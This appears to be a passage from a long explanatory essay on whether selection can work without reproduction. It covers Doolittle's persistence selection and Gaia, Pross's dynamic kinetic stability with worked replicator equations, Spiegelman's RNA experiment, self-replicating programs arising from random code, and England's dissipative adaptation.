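Okasha has since moved some way towards Doolittle. In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, Hermida and Okasha (2025) accept that Doolittle's collection undergoes a real form of natural selection, and that a trait can count as an adaptation even if selection only maintains it. They still hold that, without reproduction, selection cannot explain how a trait first arose. That must be right for a single trait, but it is slightly too strong for a combination of traits. In the example, persistence keeps the half-improved individuals in existence, which makes the combination about six times as common as it would be by chance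 alone.

### Where the improvements come from

Doolittle mainly has clades in mind. A clade, such as the mammals, is an ancestor and all its descendants. Clades grow, shrink or die out, but they do not produce daughter clades the way animals produce young. Features that help a clade last include having many species, living in many places and having many different ways of life.

In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) compares clades with bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel that holds a growing culture at constant density by draining off cells as new ones form. Given enough time, every cell in the vessel will descend from just one of the cells alive today, because all the other lines will have washed out. Suppose a mutation makes the cells of one line vary in the temperature at which they grow best. This is a handicap while the temperature is constant, because some of the cells grow badly, but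 if the temperature fluctuates, the line may outlast more uniform ones.

This lets Doolittle answer the objection that a collection without births can only shrink. Old lines die out, but the survivors keep branching into new candidates for selection. Doolittle wrote in an earlier paper that the growth of a clade "substitutes for clade reproduction" in the evolution of complex adaptations.

The supply of new variants, however, comes from dividing cells or from species that split. Doolittle expects that most traits that help a clade or a biosphere last arose because they helped something smaller reproduce. Bacteria, for instance, pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, largely because viruses and other genetic parasites spread by moving between cells. As a side effect, whole communities can adjust quickly when conditions change. He claims that differences in persistence then preserve such side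 effects, and that long-lived clades therefore have more of them than lower-level reproduction would explain.

Hermida and Okasha offer a test for such claims. Suppose selection within some species favours young animals that leave home, perhaps because this prevents inbreeding, and those species come to occupy wider ranges as a result. If their wide ranges then make these species less likely to die out, a wide range has a function for the species, although it began as a by-product. When grey squirrels drive out red ones by foraging better, competition between individual squirrels explains the whole outcome, so better foraging has no such function for the species. By this test, Doolittle's clades can have adaptations of their own, but the parts of those clades arose through reproduction, and persistence only affected which collections of parts remained.

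### A population of one

The most contested case is a single thing with no rivals. In 1974 the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life keeps the Earth habitable by regulating its environment. Dawkins and others replied that there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets, so natural selection could not have given it this ability. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (2025) quotes a 1981 review by Doolittle, an early critic, who argued that Lovelock must mean that organisms that help maintain Gaia leave more offspring than those that don't.

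Regulation itself is fairly easy to produce. In Daisyworld, a model Lovelock and Andrew Watson published in 1983, black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their planet, while white daisies reflect it and cool the planet. Black daisies spread when it is cold and white ones when it is hot, so the temperature stays near the level that suits both. But Lenton and colleagues call this a special case, because the colour that helps each daisy also happens to steady the climate. The model does not explain how living things with such properties would arise.

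A proposed process called sequential selection applies the principle of Ashby's homeostat to a planet. Life evolves a new ability, which alters the environment. If the change makes conditions worse, it may continue until the planet is barely habitable, for example with ice covering nearly all of it and life surviving only around hot springs. By then most life is gone, and so is its effect on the environment. The survivors spread again, evolve in a different direction and affect the planet differently. Destabilising arrangements are short-lived, so the planet sooner or later reaches a stable one and stays there until a new ability or an outside shock disturbs it.

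Lenton and colleagues describe the process as "satisficing rather than optimising", meaning that it stops at the first arrangement that works and cannot refine it. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, whose letters helped inspire the idea, had imagined a sort of learning through repetition over time alone, but he was sure that natural selection, which also repeats its trials across space, was much more powerful.

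Sequential selection explains why a planet should be stable, but not why it should become more stable over time. In *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, Lenton (2025) notes that such a trend can occur only if something carries over from before each collapse. He compares the planet to a gas molecule moving at random through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last. The molecule spends most of its time in the largest box, because it has more places to be there and the way out is harder to find. Similarly, Lenton argues, a rich biosphere can be put together in more ways than a poor one, and a newcomer is less likely to upset it. Large, diverse and stable states should therefore become more common over time.

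Computer models behave roughly like this. In the Flask model, simulated microbes live in a well-mixed vessel, consume some nutrients and excrete others. Mutants that can feed on another microbe's waste have an unused food supply, so they multiply, and the community comes to recycle its nutrients. Sometimes the microbes' side effects on temperature or acidity make the population crash. It usually recovers, and other microbes with the same genes take over the old recycling roles. Across many runs, total extinction becomes rarer over time.

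In the Flask model, a stock of genes carries over from one collapse to the next, and that stock exists because microbes copy their genes. Lenton stresses that the underlying tendency doesn't require biology, and cites magnetic fields that enter a superconductor through a series of increasingly stable arrangements. Stability increases there without copying at any level, but nothing forms that resembles a nutrient cycle, with parts that depend on one another.

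An equation by the geneticist George Price helps to locate the disagreement. If $z$ is the value of some trait in each member of a collection, $w$ is 1 for members that survive and 0 for those that perish, and $\Delta z$ is the amount by which a surviving member itself changes, then the average of the trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

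The first term is selection, which is positive if members with more of the trait survive more often. The second term covers changes within the survivors. In the example with 10,000 individuals, both terms contribute. For a single planet, the first term is always zero, because one member cannot do better or worse than the average. Any change in the planet falls under the second term, which one can break down into selection among its parts and changes within those parts. Bourrat (2023) uses the equation in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia* to argue that Gaia can have adaptations if there is a suitable process at a lower level, such as that of ecosystems.

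Hermida and Okasha draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of a population. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, a school class in which every child is good at music. Each child may have had years of training, or the class may admit only children who pass a music exam. Training explains why these particular children are musical, and the exam explains why the class contains them and not others. Selection works like the exam, whereas an account of how the Earth went through a series of collapses and became more stable is like the training, since it describes how one thing changed. Hermida and Okasha think such an account may be true and valuable, but not Darwinian.

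They also raise a problem of evidence that remains whatever the process is called. If a coin slightly biased towards heads lands heads on its only toss, nobody can tell whether the bias made the difference. Similarly, if a biosphere acquires a trait that improves its chances and then survives, it may have survived because of the trait or by luck.

Doolittle has tried to identify the missing population of rivals. All known life descends from one ancestor, which was already a sophisticated cell and so presumably had contemporaries whose descendants have died out. Its lineage may have outlasted the others because of features of the lineage as a whole, such as a shared genetic code that let its members use one another's genes. Hermida and Okasha reply that any such rivals vanished very early, whereas most of the features that Gaia theory is meant to explain appeared much later.

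Biogeochemical cycles are another candidate. The nitrogen cycle, for example, has lasted about 2.7 billion years, while the species that carry out its steps have come and gone. Doolittle's slogan for this is "it's the song, not the singer". *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) simulates selection between competing versions of a cycle. Outside a simulation, it is hard to decide where one cycle ends and the next begins, or which cycles compete and which support each other.

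Because Doolittle's argument has no population to draw on, it relies on the survival of the Earth's biosphere. He concedes that if there had only ever been one succession of changes, so many favourable ones in a row would have been absurdly improbable. He replies that the improbable must have happened, since we exist. He admits that this resembles anthropic reasoning, which explains a feature of the world by noting that otherwise nobody would be around to observe it, and suggests that the boundary between such reasoning and selection is not fixed. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (2026), Arthur and Wilkinson, who support Gaia themselves, find that selection by survival adds little to the anthropic principle unless the survivors also change. They criticise Doolittle's 2024 book for relying on verbal models when others had already simulated similar systems, and they see no need for a theory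 of Gaia to be Darwinian.

Luck alone is not a promising alternative, even across many planets. Arthur estimates that one random guess on each of a trillion planets would be enough to find a phrase of only about eight letters. But nobody knows how long a phrase would correspond to regulating the Earth, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The geological record gives Lenton's account some support. Most of the ways microbes obtain energy seem to have evolved early, with new ones appearing more and more slowly after about 3 billion years ago. Extinction rates between the great mass extinctions have also fallen over the last half-billion years. But innovation would also slow down if the easy inventions came first. Ice covered most of the planet as recently as about 700 million years ago, and Lenton himself finds it hard to say whether stability has increased overall.

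Other inhabited planets would provide a better test. Stars like the Sun brighten with age, so the zone in which a planet can have liquid water moves slowly outwards. If biospheres tend to stabilise and last a long time, astronomers should find many near the inner edge of that zone, or even closer to the star, on planets that would have become too hot without life. If most biospheres die out early, they should be spread evenly across the zone.

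## Dynamic kinetic stability

Life on Earth has lasted for well over three billion years, although each organism lives for only a tiny part of that time. The chemist Addy Pross thinks that life persists in a different way from rock, and that ordinary chemistry can explain the difference. He calls life's kind of persistence dynamic kinetic stability, in which a population lasts because copying keeps replacing the members that perish.

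Chemists already recognised two other kinds of stability. Water is thermodynamically stable compared with a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, because the mixture gives off energy when it turns into water, and the water does not turn back by itself. But the mixture can sit in a jar almost indefinitely, because its molecules need a spark or a catalyst to cross an energy barrier. *Stability in chemistry and biology* (Pross, 2005) describes the mixture as kinetically stable in a static way. It lasts, like a quartz grain, because nothing happens to it, whereas a replicator can last by reacting to make more of itself.

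### A population that outlasts its members

Copying cannot continue unchecked for long. Pross calculates that a single molecule that doubles 79 times becomes a mole of molecules, about $6\times10^{23}$, and that another 83 doublings would produce roughly the mass of the Earth. He therefore uses an equation that includes both a limited supply and decay:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = kMX - gX.$$

Here $X$ is the amount of the replicator and $M$ is the amount of its building blocks. The constant $k$ measures how readily the replicator copies itself, and $g$ is its hazard. The population grows when $kM>g$ and shrinks when $kM<g$, so it is steady only when $M=g/k$.

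Suppose building blocks arrive at a steady rate $s$, and making one copy uses up one block. The population then settles at $X=s/g$, which is again the production rate times the mean lifetime. With $k=2$, $g=1$ and $s=100$, it settles at 100 molecules, and $M$ stays at 0.5. Each molecule lasts one unit of time on average, so after five units probably none or one of the original 100 is left, but there are still about 100 molecules. If an accident destroys half of them, unused blocks accumulate, copying speeds up and the population recovers, but it cannot recover once there are no molecules left to copy.

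### How a slower copier can win

Call this replicator type A, and suppose that a copying error produces type B, with $k=1$ and $g=0.2$. B copies itself half as fast as A from the same supply, but it lasts five times as long.

When the first B appears, A is holding $M$ at 0.5. B then makes 0.5 copies per unit of time against a hazard of 0.2, so its numbers grow. As they grow, B uses up more blocks and pushes $M$ below 0.5, where A can no longer replace its losses. B stops growing only when $M$ reaches 0.2. By then A makes 0.4 copies per unit of time against a hazard of 1, so its numbers halve about every 1.2 units of time until it is gone.

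The winner is the type that can maintain itself on the smallest supply. Pross credits the chemist Shneior Lifson with the general result that two such replicators cannot coexist. The outcome doesn't depend on which molecule has the lower energy, so Pross thinks that selection among replicators follows a kinetic rule, based on rates, rather than the thermodynamic rule that governs other chemical reactions.

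The outcome depends on how scarce the building blocks are. If somebody keeps $M$ at 10, A grows at a rate of 19 and B at only 9.8, so A takes over the mixture because it copies faster. The two grow equally fast at $M=0.8$, and below that level durability matters more than copying speed.

### Why copying needs a supply of energy

The equation leaves out the reverse of copying, in which two copies react to give back one copy and some building blocks. If this happens at a rate $rX^2$ and nothing else destroys the replicator, the population settles where $X/M=k/r$. That ratio depends only on the energies of the replicator and its blocks, because a catalyst speeds up a reaction equally in both directions. A replicator that copied itself faster would also turn back into blocks faster, so two types would coexist in fixed proportions instead of one driving out the other.

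Selection requires copying to be effectively irreversible and replicators to break down by a different route, into products with less energy than the original building blocks. Each round of copying and decay therefore releases energy, and an outside source must keep supplying energy-rich blocks. Jeremy England's lower bound on the heat a replicator must release also links copying to dissipation.

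Pross and Pascal (2023), in *On the Emergence of Autonomous Chemical Systems through Dissipation Kinetics*, estimate how high the barrier against the reverse reaction must be. Robert Pascal, also a chemist, has worked with Pross on the concept for more than a decade. At 25 °C, a molecule in effect attempts the way back about six trillion times a second, and a higher barrier makes success rarer. The wait for a success has to be longer than the time $\tau$ that one round of copying takes, which requires a barrier of

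$$\Delta G > RT\ln\frac{\tau}{\tau_0},$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ the temperature and $\tau_0$ about $1.6\times10^{-13}$ seconds. This comes to 73 kilojoules per mole for a replicator that copies itself once a second, about 100 for once a day and 127 for once a century. A mole of photons of visible light carries between about 170 and 300. The requirement is demanding, but sunlight can meet it.

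Pross and Pascal also point out that the replicators have to be perishable. If $g$ were zero, an old type would stay around however good its successors were.

### The persistence principle

Pascal and Pross (2015), in *Stability and its manifestation in the chemical and biological worlds*, fit this into a broader account of stability. They distinguish stability as low energy from stability as lasting a long time, and consider the second more general because it covers everything at equilibrium as well as many things that are not. Their persistence principle is that systems tend to change from less persistent forms into more persistent ones. They paraphrase it as "changing things change, until they change into things that don't", and regard it as axiomatic.

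Pascal and Pross describe two mathematical routes to persistence. Ludwig Boltzmann's statistics explain why matter moves towards equilibrium, the state with the greatest number of possible arrangements. Thomas Malthus's exponential growth explains how replicators persist far from equilibrium, and why better replicators displace worse ones. Pascal and Pross think these routes produced the two forms of matter around us, inanimate and living.

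The principle doesn't hold for every individual change. Uranium-238, which has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, decays into thorium-234, which has a half-life of 24 days. The decay chain does end in stable lead, and at any moment nearly all the atoms in the chain are uranium or lead. But this only means that matter spends most of its time in the forms that last, which is as close to a tautology as "survival of the stable". The two routes are also not the only ones. A diamond at room temperature has more energy than graphite and doesn't copy itself, but it lasts.

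The claim that the more stable replicator excludes the less stable one is more substantial. It follows algebraically from the equation, but experiments must determine whether the equation describes a given molecule. Pross himself notes that some replicators coexist because their copies tend to stay stuck to their templates.

### Fountains, flames and hurricanes

Pross and Pascal (2013), in *The origin of life*, describe dynamic kinetic stability as "applicable solely to persistent replicating systems". By that definition, it cannot be an example of selection without replication. It is relevant to that subject only if the reasoning also applies to things that persist through turnover without copying themselves.

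Pross's favourite comparison is a fountain. In Mindscape's *Addy Pross on Dynamics, Stability, and Life*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he mentions the one in Geneva, which is always there although its water keeps changing. He also describes competition as one fountain sucking the water out of another. But the drops in a fountain do not make more drops. The pump supplies water at a rate that does not depend on how much is already in the air, so two fountains on one pipe can share the water indefinitely.

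The way new members form changes the ratio of A to B, even when the constants of both types stay the same. If molecules of both types form from the building blocks without help from existing molecules, each type settles at an amount proportional to $k/g$, and the ratio of A to B is two to five. If the molecules copy themselves but stay stuck to their templates, a type's growth depends roughly on the square root of its numbers. A type then grows more per molecule when it is rare, and the ratio becomes four to 25.

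| How new members form | Rate of change | B's final share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from building blocks | $kM-gX$ | 71% |
| By copying, with copies that stick to templates | $kM\sqrt{X}-gX$ | 86% |
| By free copying | $kMX-gX$ | 100% |

How readily molecules form and how long they last affect the mixture in all three cases, so sorting happens with or without copying. Only free copying eliminates the less successful type. It also lets a better type take over from a single new molecule, which would make no lasting difference if it could not copy itself.

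A flame is much closer to a replicator than a fountain is. The spark that ignites Pross's jar of hydrogen and oxygen breaks a few molecules apart. A loose hydrogen atom then reacts with the surrounding gas in a few steps that produce water and three loose hydrogen atoms, each of which lasts a tiny fraction of a second. Pross's equation describes these atoms reasonably well if $X$ is the number of loose atoms and $M$ is the unburnt gas. A steady flow of gas keeps the flame going, and flames also spread and start other flames.

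In Charbonneau's terms, a flame has multiplication without inheritance. A candle lit from a gas stove burns like any other candle, because its flame depends on the wax and the air, not on the flame that lit it. The loose hydrogen atoms in a flame are all alike, so there is no type B to replace type A.

A hurricane persists as a single object. Warm seawater evaporates into it, and the vapour releases heat as it condenses, which drives the winds. Stronger winds evaporate more water, so the storm keeps growing until friction balances the growth. It weakens over land, where the supply of seawater stops. Hurricanes compete in a way, since each leaves cooler water for the next. But next year's hurricanes form from new disturbances in the atmosphere, and a long-lived storm this year does nothing to make them last longer.

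### Networks that copy no template

Autocatalytic networks are a harder case. These are sets of chemicals whose reactions together produce more of the same chemicals, although no single molecule copies itself. Pross and Pascal's 2023 paper gives the example of the formose reaction, which makes sugars from formaldehyde. None of its steps is autocatalytic, but the cycle as a whole produces more of its intermediates than it uses up.

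Such a network can multiply, and some versions need a starter. Pross and Pascal describe cycles made only of unstable, energy-rich molecules. If the energy supply fails even briefly, the molecules break down and the cycle cannot restart by itself. While energy is supplied, the system can stay in either state, with the cycle running or without it. They see a similarity to life, since a sterile broth also stays sterile until a living cell gets in.

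The main doubt is whether such networks can improve. In 2010 the biologists Vera Vasas, Eörs Szathmáry and Mauro Santos studied a model in which clusters of molecules grow by attracting further molecules and then split. A cluster passes on its composition, meaning how many molecules of each kind it contains. The clusters passed this on so inaccurately that selection could not keep the fitter ones. The population stayed close to the mixture that the chemistry would have produced without selection.

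Two years later Vasas and other colleagues, including Szathmáry, found that a network could respond to selection if it sat inside compartments that divide and had several alternative self-sustaining cores, which compartments could gain or lose. But a network has few such cores, whereas a chain of 100 units of four kinds has about $10^{60}$ possible sequences, and a template mechanism can copy any of them. Pross and Pascal agree that autocatalytic sets have very limited evolutionary possibilities and that unlimited variation requires something like a genetic system.

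### Pross's wider definition

Pross has since stretched the term to cover things that do not replicate. He was impressed by an experiment that Jan van Esch, Rienk Eelkema and their colleagues reported in 2010. The chemists kept turning an acid into an ester by adding a reactive fuel, while another reaction kept turning the ester back into the acid. Making an ester ordinarily gives a stable product, but in this experiment the turnover maintained a gel. Pross (2021), in *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?*, treats this as a chemical system in a dynamic kinetic state, and Pross and Pascal (2023) refer to "non-replicative DKS states".

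The wider definition includes more things, but it no longer implies that one of two competitors must disappear. Pascal and Pross (2022) write in *On the Chemical Origin of Biological Cognition* that the dynamic kinetic state is not enough for a Darwinian process, which also needs replication. A year later they found no direct evidence that a simple system of this kind could get better at harvesting energy. The gel is a clear example of persistence through turnover, but nobody has shown that it adapts.

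### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

The best-known evidence for kinetic selection among molecules comes from Sol Spiegelman's laboratory, which also ran the experiment with the resistant RNA. In 1967 Donald Mills, Robert Peterson and Spiegelman prepared a similar mixture, using RNA from a virus that infects bacteria. After a while they moved a small sample into a tube of fresh ingredients, where copying continued. They repeated this 74 times, shortening the intervals as they went, so only molecules that finished copying early had many descendants in the next tube.

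The original RNA was about 4,000 units long. By the 74th transfer it had lost 83 per cent of its length and was copying much faster. The virus had needed the missing parts to infect bacteria and make new particles. In the test tube, the experimenters supplied everything needed for copying, so those parts only slowed it down.

This is selection at a high $M$. Fresh ingredients arrived before the old ones ran out, so copying quickly was an advantage, as it is for type A at $M=10$. Dynamic kinetic stability depends heavily on the surroundings. The short RNA persisted best in Spiegelman's tubes, but in nature it would have vanished at once because it could no longer infect a cell.

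The experiment fits poorly with another of Pross's claims, that selection for kinetic stability generally makes replicators more complex. He accepts that it shows selection among molecules but not growing complexity. He compares evolution to climbing a mountain, where the path occasionally goes down, and points out that bacteria persist far better than any bare molecule. A virus, too, combines RNA or DNA with a protein coat, and neither would do well without the other. In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce took a small step toward greater complexity. They turned an RNA enzyme that could double only about twice by itself into one of a pair that made each other and kept multiplying for as long as they had raw materials.

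These examples show that added parts can help a replicator, but not that replicators generally tend to gain parts. Parts that burden a replicator more than they help it disappear, as in Spiegelman's tubes. Laboratory evidence is also scarce. The review *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* found very few reported systems in which replicators both form and perish, as dynamic kinetic stability requires. Pross told Carroll that chemists had not yet made a replicating system in the dynamic kinetic state.

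### Programs that arise from random code

A more recent experiment starts without any replicators. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In their main language, only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. These let a program move along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one place to another, or repeat a stretch of code.

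In each round, or epoch, the computer picks pairs of programs at random and joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes. It runs the string for a limited number of steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. The programs can overwrite themselves and each other. Nothing scores them or rewards copying. Random mutations occasionally change a byte.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected this by compressing the whole soup, which becomes much easier when it contains many copies of the same text. They also ran several controls:

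- In runs of only 128 epochs, a takeover occurred 3 times in 1,000, so replicators were rarely present at the start.
- With one hand-written replicator added, 22 per cent of such short runs ended in a takeover. Most of the time the first copier perished before it could spread.
- With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, about half the long runs produced a takeover.

Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues concluded from the last control that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and interact, not because of random changes. Replicators also arose in other languages, but not in SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. Even in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, none arose from random code, though one that the researchers planted quickly took over.

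A follow-up by some of the same researchers (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) changes the explanation. They built a detector that recognises a single replicator in *BFF* before it spreads. The interacting soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, while drawing whole programs at random took about 29 million. Random drawing took only 450,000 when half of the bytes were instructions, and 94,000 with one further adjustment. Changing one byte in 200 at a time, with the same adjusted mixture, took 1.9 million, still fewer than the soup needed.

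People who knew the language chose these mixtures, so the comparison favors random search. Even so, it shows that interaction is not an especially good way to find the first replicator. Knierim and colleagues also blocked programs from combining long or repeatedly merged stretches of copied code. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over, because they become common only by copying themselves into other programs.

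Agüera y Arcas interprets the takeover as a case of dynamic stability. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that more effective replicators are more stable, and that Darwinian selection is equivalent to the second law of thermodynamics once stability includes populations of replicators. Under this law, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease.

The first part of this reading fits the experiment well. Individual programs can be overwritten at any time, but the text they share persists, and other programs serve as its building blocks. Copying is also nearly irreversible, because it erases whatever was there before. The second part goes too far. The second law permits the takeover, since the computer uses electricity and gives off heat, but it doesn't determine which program copies best. Pascal and Pross are more careful and treat replication as a separate route to persistence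 that has to obey the second law.

The experiment shows that replication can begin without a designed ancestor or selection for copying, but not that selection by durability started it. Bourrat's simulations, which come later, address that possibility directly.

### Whether the concept adds anything to fitness

Pross says that fitness is a special case of kinetic stability and that natural selection is a special case of kinetic selection. A critic can reply that he has only translated biology into chemical terms. The mathematics is not new. Alfred Lotka wrote about such growth equations early in the twentieth century, and ecologists have long known that the competitor that can live on the least of a shared resource tends to exclude the others.

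The translation has some uses. A chemist can measure $k$ and $g$ separately, predict which of two molecules will win, and test the prediction by mixing them, so the explanation needn't be circular. The translation also makes clear that selection among replicators requires a supply of energy and a barrier against the reverse reaction, neither of which appears in Lewontin's conditions. These are gains for the study of life's origin, but they concern replicators, for which "fitness" would often work just as well.

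A more serious objection is that dynamic kinetic stability has no common scale. Pross suggests measuring it by the size of the population that a replicator can maintain, on the grounds that a larger population is more likely to survive a disturbance. Suppose a third type, C, has $k=0.1$ and $g=0.1$. With the same supply of 100 blocks per unit of time, C alone maintains 1,000 molecules and B alone only 500. But C needs $M$ to be at least 1, and B holds it at 0.2, so B drives C to extinction, halving the population. If the building blocks came from decayed molecules instead of a steady inflow, the type that could maintain the larger population would also win the competition. The meaning of "more stable" therefore depends on how the building blocks are supplied.

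Sometimes no single number can rank the competitors. If A beats B and B beats C, but C releases a substance that poisons A, each loses to one of the others. Pross grants that kinetic stability, unlike energy, is not a fixed property of a system but depends on its surroundings. He considers this partly an advantage, because it lets replicators improve in many different ways, whereas other chemical systems all head towards equilibrium.

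Fitness has the same limitation, and biologists manage well enough by comparing organisms that live in the same place and compete for the same resources. That reply works for A and B, but it helps less with the persistence principle, which is supposed to cover diamonds, gels, hurricanes and bacteria together. A hurricane and a bacterial population can both last two weeks, but they do so for different reasons, and only the bacteria can get better at lasting by passing on the traits that helped them.

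## The theory of dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter can adapt to its surroundings without copying itself. His idea, dissipative adaptation, is that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends towards states that it reached by reliably absorbing a lot of work and releasing it as heat. If he is right, there may be many well-adapted structures "that did not have parents", as Perunov and colleagues write in the paper that sets out the theory.

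The argument combines an exact result about how hard it is to undo a change with a plausible but unproven assumption about large collections of particles. Most of the dispute is about the assumption.

### Why heat makes a change hard to undo

Imagine filming the plastic bead from the earlier example as a laser drags it through water. If someone then ran the laser's movements in reverse, how likely would the bead be to retrace its path exactly? In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks showed that the path and its reverse differ in probability by a factor that depends only on the heat released:

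$$\frac{P(\text{path})}{P(\text{reversed path})} = e^{Q/k_BT}.$$

Here $Q$ is the heat that goes into the water along the original path. The quantity $k_BT$ is roughly the energy of random thermal motion, about $4\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature, and is the unit of heat used below. A path that releases one unit is 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and a path that releases ten is about 22,000 times as likely.

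Marsland and England derive the relation by counting states of the surroundings. Suppose the water could start in any of 1,000 microscopic states, and ten of them would push the bead along the path in the film. The path then has a probability of 1 per cent. Because the laws of mechanics are reversible, exactly ten states of the water would push the bead back. But the water has absorbed heat by then, which gives it more possible states, say 100,000. The reverse path therefore has a probability of only 0.01 per cent.

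The derivation assumes that the water starts in thermal equilibrium but puts no limit on the strength of the drive. Researchers have tested the relation by repeatedly unfolding and refolding single RNA molecules and measuring the work this took, as Miller (2020) recounts in a critical essay on England's research.

### Comparing two outcomes

Nobody can track every molecule, so a useful version of the relation must describe observable outcomes, such as particles having formed a ring. Physicists call these outcomes macrostates, because many microscopic arrangements count as the same outcome. Let $P_j$ be the probability that a driven system gets from its starting macrostate to outcome $j$ in a given time. Let $R_j$ be the probability that it returns to the starting macrostate from outcome $j$ in the same time if all the velocities are reversed and the drive runs backwards. Let $\Omega_j$ and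 $\Omega_0$ be the numbers of microscopic arrangements that count as outcome $j$ and as the starting macrostate, respectively.

If the system is spread roughly evenly over the arrangements in each macrostate, adding up Crooks's relation over all the paths to outcome $j$ gives

$$\frac{R_j}{P_j} = \frac{\Omega_0}{\Omega_j}\left\langle e^{-Q}\right\rangle_j,$$

where $Q$ is in thermal units and the angle brackets mean an average over those paths. Perunov and colleagues write this equation for two possible outcomes, 1 and 2, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The size of the starting macrostate cancels, which leaves

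$$\ln\frac{P_1}{P_2} = \ln\frac{\Omega_1}{\Omega_2} + \ln\frac{R_1}{R_2} + (\Psi_1-\Phi_1) - (\Psi_2-\Phi_2).$$

$\Psi$ is the mean heat released on the way to an outcome, and $\Phi$ is a correction for how much the heat varies from path to path. If the heat follows a bell curve, $\Phi$ is half the variance.

The size term favours outcomes that can come about in many ways, just as shuffling favours a disordered pack of cards. The reversal term favours outcomes that are easier to undo, because it reflects the barriers between states. A low barrier speeds up a change in both directions, so the outcomes a system reaches soonest tend to be those it can most easily leave. The remaining term, dissipation, favours outcomes that reliably release a lot of heat. With no drive and plenty of time, the reversal term vanishes and heat comes only from drops in energy, so the equation reduces to the equilibrium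 rule that favours low-energy states.

Suppose two outcomes have equal sizes and equal reversal probabilities. One releases five thermal units on average and the other three, with the same variance. The first is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. If instead the first has a variance of 6 and the second a variance of 2, subtracting half the variance from each average leaves 2 for both, so they are equally likely. Variation makes an outcome less likely because some of the paths to it then release little heat and are easy to retrace.

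### A particle hopping between states

Perunov and colleagues illustrate the dissipation term with a particle that starts in the middle of three states in a row and can hop between them. All three states have the same energy, and the barriers between them are ten thermal units high. Without a drive, the particle is equally likely to hop left or right.

The drive now moves the left state and the left barrier up and down together by five units, much faster than the particle hops. When they are at their lowest, the particle needs only five units of energy to get over the left barrier, and it is about 148 ($e^5$) times as likely to hop left as right. Averaged over the whole cycle, it hops left about 27 times as often as right.

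A particle that hops at the best moment lands five units below where it started and loses that energy as heat. The drive then does work to raise the left state with the particle in it. But the barrier rises too, so the particle always needs the full ten units to get back. The drive helps the particle cross in only one direction, and the energy lost as heat is not available for the return.

The numbers fit the equation exactly. Leftward hops release about 4.5 units on average, and rightward hops release nothing. Subtracting the correction for variation, which is about 1.2, leaves 3.3, and $e^{3.3}$ is about 27. The sizes and reversal probabilities are the same on both sides.

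In a second model, two barriers that move in opposite phase separate the same pair of states. The particle can cross one barrier and return over the other, and the drive helps it both times. A driven system can therefore give off a great deal of heat while repeatedly returning to the state it started in. The correction for variation removes this heat from the calculation.

### Why driven matter might look adapted

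Perunov and colleagues move from one particle to a theory of adaptation by treating a collection of atoms as a single particle that hops among a vast number of arrangements. The arrangements differ in how much work they absorb from a given drive. A child on a swing gains height if someone pushes in time with the swing, and hardly moves if the timing is wrong. Similarly, a clump of particles has natural frequencies that depend on its shape, and it absorbs more work when one of them matches the frequency of the drive.

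Most changes in the clump's shape are small and soon reversed. But when the clump happens to have a shape that absorbs a lot of work from the drive, it can cross energy barriers that thermal motion alone would rarely overcome. If it then loses that energy as heat, it is unlikely to change back. These lasting changes accumulate, so the clump's eventual shape should reflect the drive and might look designed for it.

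This resembles the combination lock whose wheels stay put when they show the right letter, since in both cases a single object keeps some of its random changes. But driven matter keeps the changes that are hard to undo, whether or not they help the clump last, absorb more work or do anything else.

Perunov and colleagues also point out that a structure that keeps dissipating reliably in this way must use the work it absorbs to change its shape, and the change may spoil its ability to absorb more. They note that copying would avoid this problem, because a replicator changes the system by adding another copy of itself and keeps the pattern that absorbed the work. The theory does not require replication, but they think this advantage may explain why the most striking adaptations are found in living things.

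The claims became more modest between the 2014 preprint and the 2016 published version. The preprint's abstract argues for a general tendency of driven matter to organise itself into states that form through reliable dissipation. In the 2016 abstract, Perunov and colleagues promise only to illustrate "a simple relationship between outcome-likelihood and dissipative history", although a summary for general readers still proposes the general tendency. The published version also replaces the second hopping model with a population of two types of self-replicator. Its dissipation term includes the work a system takes from the drive and dissipates, but not the heat released by falling to a lower energy. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026), which applies the theory to a quantum system, uses a similar division into energy, kinetics and the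 history of absorbed work.

### What does not follow from the equation

In England's theory, the outcome that releases the most heat can still be unlikely if it is small, hard to reach or unreliable, so the theory does not imply that matter maximises dissipation. In his reply to Miller, England compares the equation to the one for equilibrium, which does not imply that all water must be ice, because low energy favours ice but high entropy favours vapour.

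The theory also does not imply that the final state dissipates the most. The hopping particle eventually spends about 93 per cent of its time in the left state, but it dissipates nothing while it stays there. The drive does work when it raises the state's energy and gets the same amount back when it lowers that energy. England has made the same point with a goblet. Sound at the right pitch makes it vibrate strongly and absorb energy, but the most likely result may be a pile of broken glass, which no longer resonates.

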